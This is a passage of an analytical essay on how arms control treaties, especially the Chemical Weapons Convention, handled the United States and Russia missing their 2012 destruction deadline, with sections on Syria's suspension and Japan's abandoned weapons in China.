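# How treaties survive when powerful parties miss binding deadlines, and what AI agreements can learn

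## What a binding deadline is and what follows when it is missed

Arms control treaties limit or ban weapons, and some also set a date by which states must destroy the weapons they hold. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which nearly every state has joined, bans chemical weapons and set 29 April 2012 as the final deadline for destroying existing stocks. The United States and Russia, which held by far the largest stocks, both missed that deadline by years. No state left the convention over the delay, nobody imposed sanctions, and the destruction continued under international inspection. Agreements on artificial intelligence have begun to include dates too, so it matters in practice why a treaty can survive such a clear failure by its strongest members.

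### Legal, political and voluntary dates

A dated obligation is a duty that a party must carry out by a stated date, and slippage is carrying it out late, by months or years. The possible responses to slippage depend first on what kind of promise the date belongs to.

A binding deadline is a date in a treaty that each state party, meaning each state that has joined the treaty, is legally required to meet. The basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda*, is that states must keep the agreements they make. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for other treaties, adds that a state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

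Other dates bind only politically, because governments agree on them but choose not to make them law. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which East and West made promises about security and human rights, was a political commitment of this kind, with no legal force by its own terms. Yet *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) counts it among the human rights texts that helped set off the revolutions of the 1980s.

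A voluntary commitment is weaker still. It is a public promise by a government or company that has no legal force, even when it sets a date. It may still be made under pressure. Chayes and Chayes describe how Japanese steelmakers agreed to limit their sales to the United States during the Nixon administration. World trade rules forbade an official quota, but the steelmakers could guess that a similar restriction might follow if they refused.

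Parties can use the remedies of treaty law only if the missed date was legally binding. If it was political or voluntary, they can still respond with retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts such as criticising the party publicly or withdrawing a favour.

Treaties also differ in how strict their deadlines are. *Train Wreck*, a 2013 study of the missed chemical weapons deadline by the law professor David Koplow, compares several. A protocol on explosive remnants of war sets no date and requires states to clear them "as soon as feasible". The Chemical Weapons Convention set a final date that could "in no case" fall more than fifteen years after the treaty took effect. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 gave parties nine months to destroy their stocks, and no country reported any trouble doing so. That record is weak evidence of compliance, because the treaty had no verification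 and defectors later revealed that the Soviet Union had secretly kept its weapons and continued developing them.

### What the other parties may do

A state party that misses a legally binding date is in breach. The other parties have more options if the breach is material. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as either repudiating the treaty or breaking a rule essential to achieving its "object or purpose".

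Whether lateness qualifies is open to argument. The purpose of a disarmament treaty is to get rid of the weapons, and a state that destroys them late still achieves that. Rogelio Pfirter, when he headed the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, argued similarly that the treaty's success need not depend on any particular date. Koplow disagrees, because the negotiators set benchmarks at three, five, seven and ten years and ruled out anything beyond fifteen. He thinks they could hardly have shown more clearly that the pace was part of the bargain. His seems the better reading of a treaty with such specific deadlines, though it would be a poor reading of "as soon as feasible". No court or treaty body has ruled on the point.

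Missing a deadline can be a material breach whether a party tried in good faith and could not finish in time or chose not to comply, because the legal definition has no mental element. Other governments care a great deal about the difference, though. Koplow finds the American and Russian delay far less offensive than the conduct of Libya under Gaddafi, who hid usable chemical weapons to keep them. A state that announces in advance that it will miss the deadline also takes a legal risk, because on one view it might be repudiating the treaty. The law is unclear on whether a promise to finish later is enough to rebut that.

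For a treaty with many members, a material breach opens three responses under Article 60:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend the treaty or terminate it, either toward the defaulting state alone or among everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other party may suspend the treaty for itself, if the treaty is of such a kind that one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the rest.

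The rule is simpler for a treaty between two states. A material breach by one entitles the other to invoke that breach as a ground for ending or suspending the treaty, according to the text reprinted by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO).

None of this is automatic. A state that wants to use Article 60 must give written notice, wait at least three months and go through dispute settlement if the other side objects. There are few examples of its use. Commentators have suggested that suspension by any party suits arms control, where one violator can undermine the whole scheme. It suits a general ban less well. A state that suspended the Chemical Weapons Convention toward the United States would still owe every other member the duty not to possess chemical weapons, so it is unclear what the state would have gained.

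Countermeasures do not require a material breach. A state injured by another's violation may temporarily break one of its own obligations toward the violator to push it back into compliance. That obligation can come from a different treaty, such as one on trade concessions or police cooperation, or from another arms control accord. A countermeasure must not involve force or infringe basic human rights, it must be proportionate to the original wrong, and the injured state must ordinarily have tried to negotiate first. In 2011 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, rejected Greece's attempt to justify its conduct toward Macedonia as a countermeasure. The aim must also be to induce compliance, not to punish, so countermeasures are hard to justify against a state that misses a deadline because it really cannot work faster.

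Any party may withdraw, including one that has missed its deadline. The usual clause in arms control treaties lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state judges this for itself, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention it need only give 90 days' notice. In 2013 Koplow could find just two uses of such a clause: the American exit in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and North Korea's exit in 2003 from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States has since left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in 2019. A late party could in theory withdraw, complete the required work outside the treaty and then rejoin. This would avoid the charge of continuing violation but do the treaty far more harm than the missed deadline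 had.

### Why the excuses seldom fit

A state that misses a deadline may argue that its failure was not wrongful. Koplow applied three doctrines to the chemical weapons case and found that none supported this argument.

Under Article 61 of the Vienna Convention, a state can claim impossibility only if an object indispensable to carrying out the treaty has permanently disappeared or been destroyed. A state that is late in disarming is in nearly the opposite position, because its weapons still exist. Expense does not qualify either. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to release Hungary from a joint project with Slovakia to build locks on the Danube, although the project had lost much of its economic justification and attitudes to the environment had changed.

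Article 62 applies to a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. If a deadline has an extension clause, a party that invokes Article 62 over a delay will almost automatically fail the first condition, because the clause shows that the negotiators expected delay and decided how much to accept. The discovery of unknown stocks, which happened in Albania and Libya, would come closer to meeting the test than rising costs would.

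*Force majeure* covers an irresistible force or unforeseen event, such as an earthquake or a war, that makes performance materially impossible. In the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* case between New Zealand and France, the tribunal held that it does not apply when performance has only become more difficult or burdensome. A state cannot invoke *force majeure* if it caused the situation or accepted the risk of it.

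Even an honest mistake about the timetable gives a state little help. Article 48 lets a state escape a treaty it joined on the basis of a factual error, but not if its own conduct contributed to the error or it had reason to suspect one. A government that misjudged its own destruction programme would struggle to show that neither exception applies.

Most delays come from problems with money, management, untried technology or local opposition, and a determined government could usually have done something about each of these. The law therefore has no settled rule for a party that is late, open about it and partly to blame, so treaty members have had to improvise.

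### Ways of handling a late party

They have five main ways of doing so, which differ in what becomes of the underlying duty.

| Response | Effect on the duty | Is the late party in breach? | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The date moves, under a rule in the agreement | No | Usually a vote of the parties |
| Accommodation | Duty and date stand, with new conditions on top | Yes, though the decision may avoid the word | Enough parties to pass a decision |
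| Amendment | The text itself changes | Not after the amendment takes effect | All or nearly all parties |
| Reinterpretation through practice | The text stays, but its accepted meaning loosens | No, if the parties really do agree | All parties, at least tacitly |
| Silence | None | Yes, but nobody records it | Nobody |

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has a generous extension rule. A state has eight years to destroy its stockpile. It may then ask a meeting of the parties for up to four more years and, in exceptional circumstances, for further extensions of up to four years each. Each request must set out the reasons for the delay, the plan for finishing, the money and equipment available, and the quantity left to destroy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, allowed only one extension of the final deadline, for up to five years, and in the early 1990s experts thought even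 that was probably unnecessary. Koplow warns that a fixed deadline can put an honest party in breach, while unlimited extensions can let a reluctant party put off its duty forever.

Accommodation is a collective decision to keep a late party inside the agreement on stated conditions, such as regular reports and visits, once the extension rule allows no more time. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention made such a decision in 2011. The original duty and the breach both continue after such a decision, because the convention's governing bodies act on behalf of the states parties and have no express power to cancel a violation.

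Amendment is the cleanest remedy but the least practical. To amend the Chemical Weapons Convention, a third of the members must support calling a conference, a majority must vote in favour with nobody against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. One hostile government can therefore block an amendment, and members also fear that opening the text to one change will lead others to propose their own. A faster procedure exists for administrative and technical matters, but it would be hard to argue that a final disarmament date is either.

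Reinterpretation relies on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, under which the parties' later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it establishes their agreement on the meaning. If the leading members miss a deadline and nobody objects, the deadline may become less strict. This argument is hard to make when a party keeps objecting, as Iran did over chemical weapons. Reinterpretation would also have a drawback if it succeeded, because the looser reading would apply to every party, not just the late one.

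In 2007 Albania narrowly missed its deadline for destroying a small chemical weapons stockpile, without requesting the extension that would have solved the problem. The response was almost silent. The convention's executive council expressed concern and monitored the situation but never raised sanctions, and the matter ended well. Silence can still have legal effects later, because a state can waive its objection to another's wrongful act. Koplow suggests that the Albanian case might serve as one precedent in a pattern of practice that makes the deadline less strict.

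### Management or enforcement

Whether such leniency is wise depends on why states keep their agreements. Chayes and Chayes hold that states rarely violate treaties deliberately, and they trace most failures to three other causes. Treaty language is often ambiguous. Many states lack the money, skills or administration to do what they promised. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully met the duty to report their consumption of the chemicals concerned, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not do so without help. Large social and economic changes also take time, so judging compliance on any one day can mislead. Limited capacity and slow change bear directly on deadlines, but ambiguity matters less because a calendar date is among the clearest terms a treaty can contain.

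They favour management as the remedy, which means technical and financial help, better ways to settle disputes, openness about performance and steady pressure on the party to explain itself. This pressure is a way to tell whether a party is unable or unwilling to comply. A party that has to justify its conduct in one forum after another runs out of excuses, and if none of them is good, it must either comply or openly defy the treaty.

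Chayes and Chayes's best example is the radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of national territory. The United States objected for years and tied the issue to progress on later agreements, but never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes conclude that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, much as the police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. They accept that an especially egregious violation by a major player could still cause a treaty regime to collapse.

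Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but dispute what follows from it. They imagine a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and makes no more mistakes than before. The rehearsals may have been useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they may choose ones that are easy to keep. The measure should therefore be depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

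A model of two countries that agree to cut tariffs gives the argument its shape. Each country does well if both keep the bargain and better, for a while, if it alone cheats. The other side can punish cheating by going back to high tariffs for a number of periods, T. Cheating does not pay as long as

$$D - C \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{t}\,(C - N)$$

where C is a country's benefit per period when both comply, D its benefit in the period when it cheats, N its benefit when both have gone back to high tariffs, and δ the weight that it puts on the next period compared with the present one. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation on the left rises faster than the benefits of the treaty do. Downs and colleagues start from tariffs of 100 per cent and set δ at 0.95. A threat of two periods is then enough to support a cut of 5 per cent, while even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than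 about 37 per cent. Those figures depend on the assumptions. The general result is that deeper agreements need heavier punishments, and that a punishment works only if it costs the violator at least as much as the violation brought in.

The record of nuclear arms control gives them some support. The first strategic arms agreement of 1972 froze missile launchers at roughly the numbers that each side had or was already building, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. According to figures in Koplow, Russia already met two of New START's three limits when the treaty took effect in February 2011, with 521 deployed missiles and bombers against a limit of 700 and 1,537 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550. Only its total of deployed and non-deployed systems was too high, at 865 against a limit of 800, and it had seven years to bring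 that down. By contrast, parties repeatedly violated the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which Downs and colleagues regard as the most ambitious arms control agreement of all. Misunderstanding or lack of capacity cannot explain why two American aircraft carriers came out at nearly 36,000 tons against a maximum of 33,000, or why a Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent over its announced size.

Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than two decades, governments limited the oil that a tanker could discharge at sea, with poor results. In 1978 they began to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that inspectors could easily check for a tank, whereas nobody could watch every discharge. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.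 The two explanations are compatible, since a port can detain a ship only for a fault that its inspectors can find. The Krasnoyarsk case also gives both camps some support, because Downs and colleagues count linkage to other negotiations as a form of enforcement.

The point about easy treaties is hard to answer, and Chayes and Chayes barely try to prove their own view that states are generally willing to comply. They call it a background assumption, which they adopt because it is useful, though nobody can verify it. But the INF Treaty of 1987 is a difficult case for the enforcement view. It gave the United States and the Soviet Union three years to eliminate a whole class of missiles. This was a deep cut with no provision for punishment, and both sides finished on time. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is no guide to what it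 would have done without a treaty. That may be right, but they could say the same of almost any deep agreement that states kept.

Both works imply something about missed destruction deadlines, although neither is about them. If the management view is correct, a late party is usually willing to meet the deadline but unable to. It will report the delay, accept help and inspection, and eventually finish, and the other parties do best to keep working with it. If the enforcement view is correct, lateness should be rare where the deadline demands little and common where parties gain from delay, and it should last until someone imposes a penalty that outweighs the gain. The law of countermeasures makes such a penalty harder to impose, because it ties the response to the gravity of the wrong and not to the violator's gain.

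The chemical weapons case cannot show which of the two views is right. Koplow judges that the United States and Russia neither sought nor obtained any military advantage from being late, and under both views a treaty will survive without sanctions when delay brings almost no gain. The views differ on whether it will survive without them when a state gains from each month of delay.

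## Chemical weapons: the United States and Russia miss the final date

### The timetable and its single extension

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. A state that owned chemical weapons had to begin destroying them within two years. It had to destroy 1 per cent of its stock within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of it within ten. This schedule covered Category 1 weapons, which include nerve agents such as sarin and blister agents such as mustard. Almost all of the American and Russian stocks were in this category. Separate rules apply to weapons that one state abandoned in another, such as those Japan left in China.

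A state that could not finish by April 2007 could ask for more time. It had to apply by the ninth year, explain the delay and submit a plan for the remaining work. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, the Executive Council of 41 states made a recommendation and the Conference of the States Parties, to which all members belong, decided. The Conference could grant only as much extra time as necessary, up to the fifteen-year limit of 29 April 2012.

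Negotiators included the extra five years mainly for Russia. Koplow quotes the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar, who told the Senate in 1994 that Russian diplomats had foreseen trouble with a ten-year limit, and that the compromise made an extension unlikely but possible. At the same hearings, American officials assured senators that ten years would be enough for their own programme.

The extension rule worked for South Korea and India, which had smaller stocks of roughly 2,000 tonnes each. They obtained extra time and finished within it, South Korea in July 2008 and India in March 2009. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000. On 8 December 2006 the Conference extended both countries' deadlines to April 2012. By the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed about 60 per cent of its stock and the United States about 90 per cent, according to *The OPCW's Arrangements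 for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*. The remaining American stock, nearly 2,850 tonnes, was larger than the entire original stock of any other member except Russia.

In its extension request of April 2006, the U.S. government wrote that it did not expect to meet the 2012 date, and it estimated that it would have destroyed only about two thirds of its stock by then. The other members granted the extension. They knew it was too short, but the convention did not let them offer a longer one.

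### Why both programmes ran late

When Congress ordered the destruction of the American stock in 1985, officials expected the work to take nine years and cost $1.7 billion. By 2012 the projected cost had passed $38 billion, partly because the weapons were hard to destroy. Most contained explosives as well as poison, some were corroded or leaking, and in some the liquid had partly solidified. Environmental permits also took longer than planned. After the attacks of September 2001, officials moved resources to two sites whose large tanks of agent looked most exposed to terrorists, which delayed work elsewhere. Congress's auditors also complained for years about confused management.

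Two choices by Congress caused much of the delay. The Army had considered shipping the mainland weapons to three central incinerators, but voters worried about accidents on the way, and in 1994 Congress banned moving chemical weapons between states. The Army therefore had to build a plant at every storage site. In 2010 the Pentagon concluded that shipping the last weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017, but the ban was still in force.

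The other choice was how to destroy the weapons. People living near some of the sites did not want an incinerator releasing even traces of hazardous material. The National Academy of Sciences had judged incineration safe, and the Army wanted to keep it. Congress nevertheless required different methods at Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, although nobody had yet shown that an alternative would work on the necessary scale. Both plants were designed to use neutralisation, which breaks down the agent with hot water and leaves a liquid that needs further treatment. By January 2012 the United States had emptied its seven other sites, but the plants at Pueblo and Blue Grass were still under construction.

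Koplow treats the change of method as a cause of delay, but some local people saw it as an achievement. *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) quotes Craig Williams, who led the citizens' commission at Blue Grass, as saying that the main challenge was to make the military abandon a technology it had picked without public input. The American delay was therefore partly a choice. Congress put safety and local consent ahead of the date, though it did not choose to keep the weapons.

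Russia's main problem was money. Its finances were poor after the Soviet collapse, and it did not begin destruction until December 2002. It reached the 1 per cent milestone in April 2003, almost three years late. It then relied on foreign aid to build its plants. Koplow puts American support for the plant at Shchuch'ye at $1 billion and the German contribution at $475 million, with smaller sums from Canada and Britain. Russia and its donors argued over cost sharing, liability for accidents and Russian secrecy. In 2012 Russia complained that it had received only $970 million, about 48 per cent of what foreign governments had promised. That total is hard to reconcile with the donors' figures. Russia had rejected incineration as primitive and chosen neutralisation, so it did not suffer from a late change of method as the United States did.

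Russia was late for reasons of its own and finished almost six years before the United States. A 1996 Senate report had warned that any American delay would probably cause an equal or greater one in Russia. But with no military advantage at stake, neither government had much reason to slow down in response to the other's delay.

### What the members decided in 2011

In October 2009 the Council asked its chair to start informal talks about the deadline. The members had few options. Amendment was impractical because one negative vote blocks it. In 2010 the Conference also warned against anything that would lead to rewriting or reinterpreting the convention. Sanctions had little support. An unnamed ambassador to the OPCW, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline* (2011), called them "counterproductive". He expected accusations to multiply if the date arrived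 without an agreed response, and he thought the timing of a decision was almost as important as its content.

On 1 December 2011, five months before the deadline, the Conference adopted decision C-16/DEC.11, published as the OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). The decision covered Russia, the United States and Libya. Libya had a much smaller stock, and its work to destroy it had stopped in February 2011 when a heating unit failed. Civil war and a United Nations embargo then kept the replacement part from arriving.

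The preamble repeats that 29 April 2012 is the final date and that further extensions are "not possible". It notes the three states' "unequivocal commitment" to destroying their weapons and attributes their inability to finish in time to reasons unrelated to that commitment. It makes no finding of breach, and the words "breach" and "violation" do not appear.

The operative part is conditional. The Council was to meet immediately after the deadline and hear from the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, whether the three states had met it and how much each still had to destroy. If any had missed it, the following measures applied:

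- The late state had to finish "in the shortest time possible", under inspection, and pay for both the destruction and the inspections.
- It had to give the Council a detailed plan with a planned completion date, the quantities it would destroy each year and the plants it would use.
- At every regular Council session it had to report on progress and on its efforts to speed up, and to brief members in a closed meeting.
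- The Director-General had to submit separate written reports, based on what the OPCW's own inspectors had found.
- The Conference would review the matter every year, and the less frequent Review Conference would examine it more fully.
- The late state had to invite the Council's chair, the Director-General and a delegation of members to see its plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament. Russia and the United States would receive these visits in alternate years.

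Much of this was already in place. States with extensions had been reporting every 90 days since 2007, and the Conference had set up the programme of visits in December 2006. The accommodation kept those conditions in force after the extensions no longer protected the late states from being in breach. Its most important addition was the planned completion date.

That date was also the weak point, because each late state set its own and the Council could only "consider and note" it. The American target was 2021 while the members were negotiating, but the plan the United States submitted in April 2012 gave September 2023. Koplow also points to the decision's cautious verbs. It uses the binding "shall" only for finishing the work and paying for it, which the convention already required, and the softer "is to" for plans, reports and visits.

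### Iran's objection

The vote was 101 to 1. The OPCW normally works by consensus, but its members accepted a vote rather than let one state block the text. The same unnamed ambassador recalled that an earlier break with consensus, over the removal of a Director-General in 2002, had been "traumatic".

Iran cast the only vote against the decision. It wanted the text to recognise non-compliance, refer the matter to the United Nations, set a short time limit for destroying the remaining weapons and call a special conference to review progress. Its ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, called the American position "a clear-cut case of non-compliance". Iran could speak with some authority, since Iraq had used chemical weapons against it on a large scale in the 1980s. But Abadi's speech did not mention Russia, which had about five times as much left to destroy as the United States. The American ambassador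 dismissed the speech as a political rant. Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the convention, told the Arms Control Association that Iran's dissent seemed to have more to do with the dispute over its nuclear programme (*Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, 2012).

Batsanov may have been right about the motive, but the objections still deserve an answer. Iran had good grounds for saying that the United States would not be complying. It also had reason to worry about an open-ended timetable, since Russia later postponed its own date by five years without penalty. But a short fixed limit would have been no better, because the plants at Pueblo and Blue Grass did not yet work and the United States would have missed that deadline too.

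### A breach, or a way of managing one

Koplow agrees with Iran's legal case against the United States but, like nearly everyone else, believes the Americans acted in good faith. He does not think that destroying 90 per cent of the stock clears the United States of material breach. He argues that American officials would never accept such a defence from North Korea or Iran if either admitted to an illegal nuclear arsenal but pointed out that it was tiny compared with the American one.

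Koplow objects to the lack of candour as much as to the lateness. American diplomats spoke of an "inability to meet the deadline" and avoided the word "violation". For years they disclosed the delay mostly in informal presentations, partly because an early official admission might have counted as a breach. Koplow thinks the United States should have acknowledged the violation publicly and accepted the consequences. He believes that avoiding blame through skilful diplomacy served the country badly in the long run, because it has a strong interest in other states taking arms control deadlines seriously.

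The *American Journal of International Law* article, subtitled "An Informal Noncompliance Procedure", interprets the same decision differently. Environmental treaties often include a formal noncompliance procedure, which helps a state return to compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The chemical weapons negotiators never discussed one, according to the article's author, who took part in the last eighteen months of the talks. Perhaps they thought the extension rule already covered lateness. In 2011 the members created a similar process using the Conference's general power to decide any matter within the convention's scope.

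They did not use Article XII, the convention's provision on sanctions, which did not fit the situation. It allows the Conference to restrict or suspend a member's rights if the Council has asked that member to correct a problem and the member has failed to do so in the time allowed. The Council had made no such request. Governments also disagreed about who could declare a state non-compliant. The United States had long argued that each member should judge this for itself, while other governments had wanted an international body to decide.

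The 2011 decision repeated that late states must pay their own costs, whereas the comparable environmental procedures can offer help to a state that lacks money or skills. This difference mattered little for the United States. Russia continued to receive aid, but through separate arrangements with donors.

The two readings are compatible, because a state can break a rule and then go through a process in which nobody calls it a violation. The United States had one legal argument it might have used to deny any breach. The convention requires states to give the "highest priority" to safety and the environment when they destroy their weapons, and Congress had changed the method for those reasons. The journal article questions whether this duty overrides the deadline. It also notes that American diplomats did not explicitly rely on this argument in 2011, and that it would not have helped Russia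 or Libya.

Koplow has the stronger legal argument, but his advice to admit the breach is harder to assess because nobody tried it. An admission might have opened treaty-law remedies to other members, but these were of little use against a country that was late in destroying its weapons. The legal risk was therefore probably modest, and an admission would have taken away Iran's best argument. But an American admission would also have put pressure on Russia and Libya to make one, and the three countries might not all have supported a text that called them violators. Reporting and destruction continued without an admission, but later governments were left with no clear statement that missing the deadline was a breach.

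### How the late states finished

After the deadline passed, the Director-General reported that Libya, Russia and the United States had been unable to meet it, and the Council expressed concern. The measures then took effect. The United States gave the OPCW its plan and an assurance that it would continue work on the last 10 per cent of its stockpile as fast as practicable (OPCW, 2012).

Russia first planned to finish in December 2015, but in December 2014 it moved the date to the end of 2020. *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* (Horner, 2015) reports that a Russian general told a visiting Council delegation that some munitions had proved unusually complicated and expensive to destroy, so officials had taken money from the unfinished plant at Kizner to pay for the work. He said new safety rules had then delayed Kizner further. Russia told the Conference that the pace of destruction would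 depend on "the actual economic situation as it unfolds". By then it had destroyed about 85 per cent of its stock.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, more than five years after the treaty deadline and over three years before its revised date. Two specialists whom Koplow cites predicted in 2012 that it would finish between 2017 and 2019. Their prediction was closer than either official date, which suggests that treaty members should not rely only on a late state's own forecast.

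The United States kept closer to its overall completion date than to its planned dates for individual sites. The table compares the April 2012 schedule, as Koplow gives it, with the dates in the Department of War's *US Completes Chemical Weapons Stockpile Destruction Operations* (2023).

| Site | Share of the original US stock | Destruction planned in 2012 | Actual destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
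| Pueblo, Colorado | 8.5 per cent (2,371 tonnes) | 2015 to 2019 | March 2015 to 22 June 2023 |
| Blue Grass, Kentucky | 1.7 per cent (475 tonnes) | 2020 to late 2023 | June 2019 to 7 July 2023 |

Pueblo started on time but finished at least three and a half years late. This did not affect the final date, because Blue Grass was always due to finish last and began earlier than planned. A single national completion date would have hidden the delay at Pueblo, but the decision called for annual quantities at each plant, so the Council could notice it.

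Koplow also correctly predicted a gap in destruction between the closing of the last incinerator in January 2012 and the opening of Pueblo in 2015. The United States had destroyed about 24,900 tonnes by April 2012, and Horner gives the same total for December 2014. For nearly three years the American reports described construction while the stock hardly shrank. A rule requiring a minimum amount of destruction each year would have put the United States in further default during this period, even though it was building the plants it needed to finish.

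The reporting and visits continued throughout. Council delegations visited the Pueblo depot in May 2013 and Colorado again in 2019. In one of its regular reports to the OPCW, the United States described payments to encourage the contractor at Pueblo to finish early without compromising safety. Members also relaxed the routine a little. The OPCW's *Review of the Implementation of Decision C-16/DEC.11* (2016) records that the Council recommended in 2016 cancelling an extra day of review planned for the 2017 Conference, because it considered the regular reports sufficient.

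These reports were most reliable about destruction that had already happened. The OPCW (2021) reported that its staff had verified the destruction of 26,804 tonnes, or 96.52 per cent of the American stock, by 31 May 2021. Inspectors could not verify in the same way whether the rest would be destroyed on time. Two years earlier, the Director-General's assessment of the American programme (OPCW, 2019) drew on information from the United States itself, which had said that it was on track.

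The United States destroyed its last chemical munition, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023, more than eleven years after the treaty deadline and twelve weeks before the planned completion date of 30 September. The OPCW (2023) confirmed that its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared.

It is hard to say how much the 2011 decision helped the United States and Russia finish destroying their stockpiles. Both might well have finished about when they did without it. Congress was already paying for the last two American plants, and the 2023 date followed a Pentagon review of their cost and schedule. But the decision kept the issue before members at every meeting and gave them a date against which to judge the late states.

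### Why 2023 was not an extended deadline

Some accounts of how the United States finished destroying its chemical weapons misstate its legal position. Rozei writes that the OPCW gave the United States "two five-year extensions" and that these moved the final deadline to September 2023. *The Chemical Disarmament and the United States* (Nayan 2023) similarly describes a revised deadline "which was extended a few times".

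The Conference never extended the final deadline beyond April 2012. The United States set the September 2023 date itself, under the 2011 decision. A second five-year extension would have ended in 2017. The mistaken belief that the Conference granted one may come from 2003, when it gave the United States three more years to reach the 45 per cent milestone.

The difference matters to anyone using the case as a precedent. The convention allowed no further extension, so the United States remained in breach for eleven years. The other members kept working with it, and the convention survived. If they had been able to grant a second extension, the United States would have been in compliance until 2023, and the case would show only that a flexible rule can accommodate a long delay.

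### Syria and the weapons nobody declared

The members have been harsher toward a state that used chemical weapons and hid them. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and by the end of 2014 its declared weapons were gone. Investigators later found that it had carried out chemical attacks, and it had not declared everything it possessed. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria a list of measures to complete. Syria did not do so, and on 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the OPCW. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022), this was the first time the Conference had suspended a member's rights under Article XII.

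The vote was 87 to 15. The Oman Observer (2021) reports 34 abstentions and lists Russia, China and Iran among the states against. In 2011 Iran had demanded a firm legal response to American lateness, but it now opposed one against Syria. The United States supported the motion while it still held close to 1,000 tonnes of its own chemical weapons, nine years after the deadline. Most members evidently considered an openly declared stock that was shrinking under inspection much less serious than a hidden one and the use of poison gas.

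Syria remained suspended until after Bashar al-Assad fell in 2024 and a new government began to cooperate with inspectors. In November 2025 the Conference authorised the Council to restore Syria's rights and declared that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, in a decision that 67 states sponsored (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). The case is weak evidence that suspension changes behaviour, because the State Department found no meaningful effort by Assad's government to meet the conditions in the months after the suspension vote, and cooperation began only after he lost power.

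Syria also shows the limits of the 2023 milestone. Inspectors measure progress against the total a state has declared, so a government can destroy all of its declared weapons on time and still have others. Newsday (2026) reports that the new Syrian authorities were willing to destroy previously hidden stocks. Gaddafi's hidden weapons, including several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, also became known only under a new government, in 2011.

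Doubts remain about Russia too. In its 2022 report the U.S. Department of State listed Russia, Syria, Iran and Burma as violating the convention. This was one government's judgement, and the United States is a rival of some of the countries it accused. But in October 2021, 44 other countries joined it in formally questioning Russia about the August 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a chemical agent. Russia had destroyed the last of its declared stock almost three years before the attack.

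## Japan's abandoned chemical weapons in China

The chemical weapons that the Japanese army left in China at the end of the Second World War were not part of the total that the OPCW confirmed as destroyed in 2023. The convention gave Japan until 2007 to destroy them. Japan is still digging them up, and the Executive Council has approved a later date four times, most recently the end of 2027.

### A duty of unknown size

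Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another member's territory must destroy them and provide the money, experts, technology and facilities. The state where they lie must provide "appropriate cooperation", according to the passages that China (2023) quotes in a position paper on the dispute. In July 1999 Japan signed a memorandum with China accepting this duty and promising to destroy all the weapons on the convention's terms, as Chen and Zhao report in *日遗化武销毁进程严重滞后，国际社会敦促日方切实履约* (2026), an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

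Neither government knew how many weapons there were. China's paper says Japanese troops buried them or dumped them in rivers and lakes shortly before Japan's defeat in 1945, and it reports more than 120 sites in 18 provinces and regions. The largest is Haerbaling, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. The declaration to the OPCW put 300,000 to 400,000 items there, and the OPCW (2017) was still using an estimate of 330,000. Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府), which runs the project, now gives a much lower figure. Its annual account of the work at Haerbaling, *ハルバ嶺事業* (2026), puts the number at 十数万, which means roughly 110,000 to 190,000.

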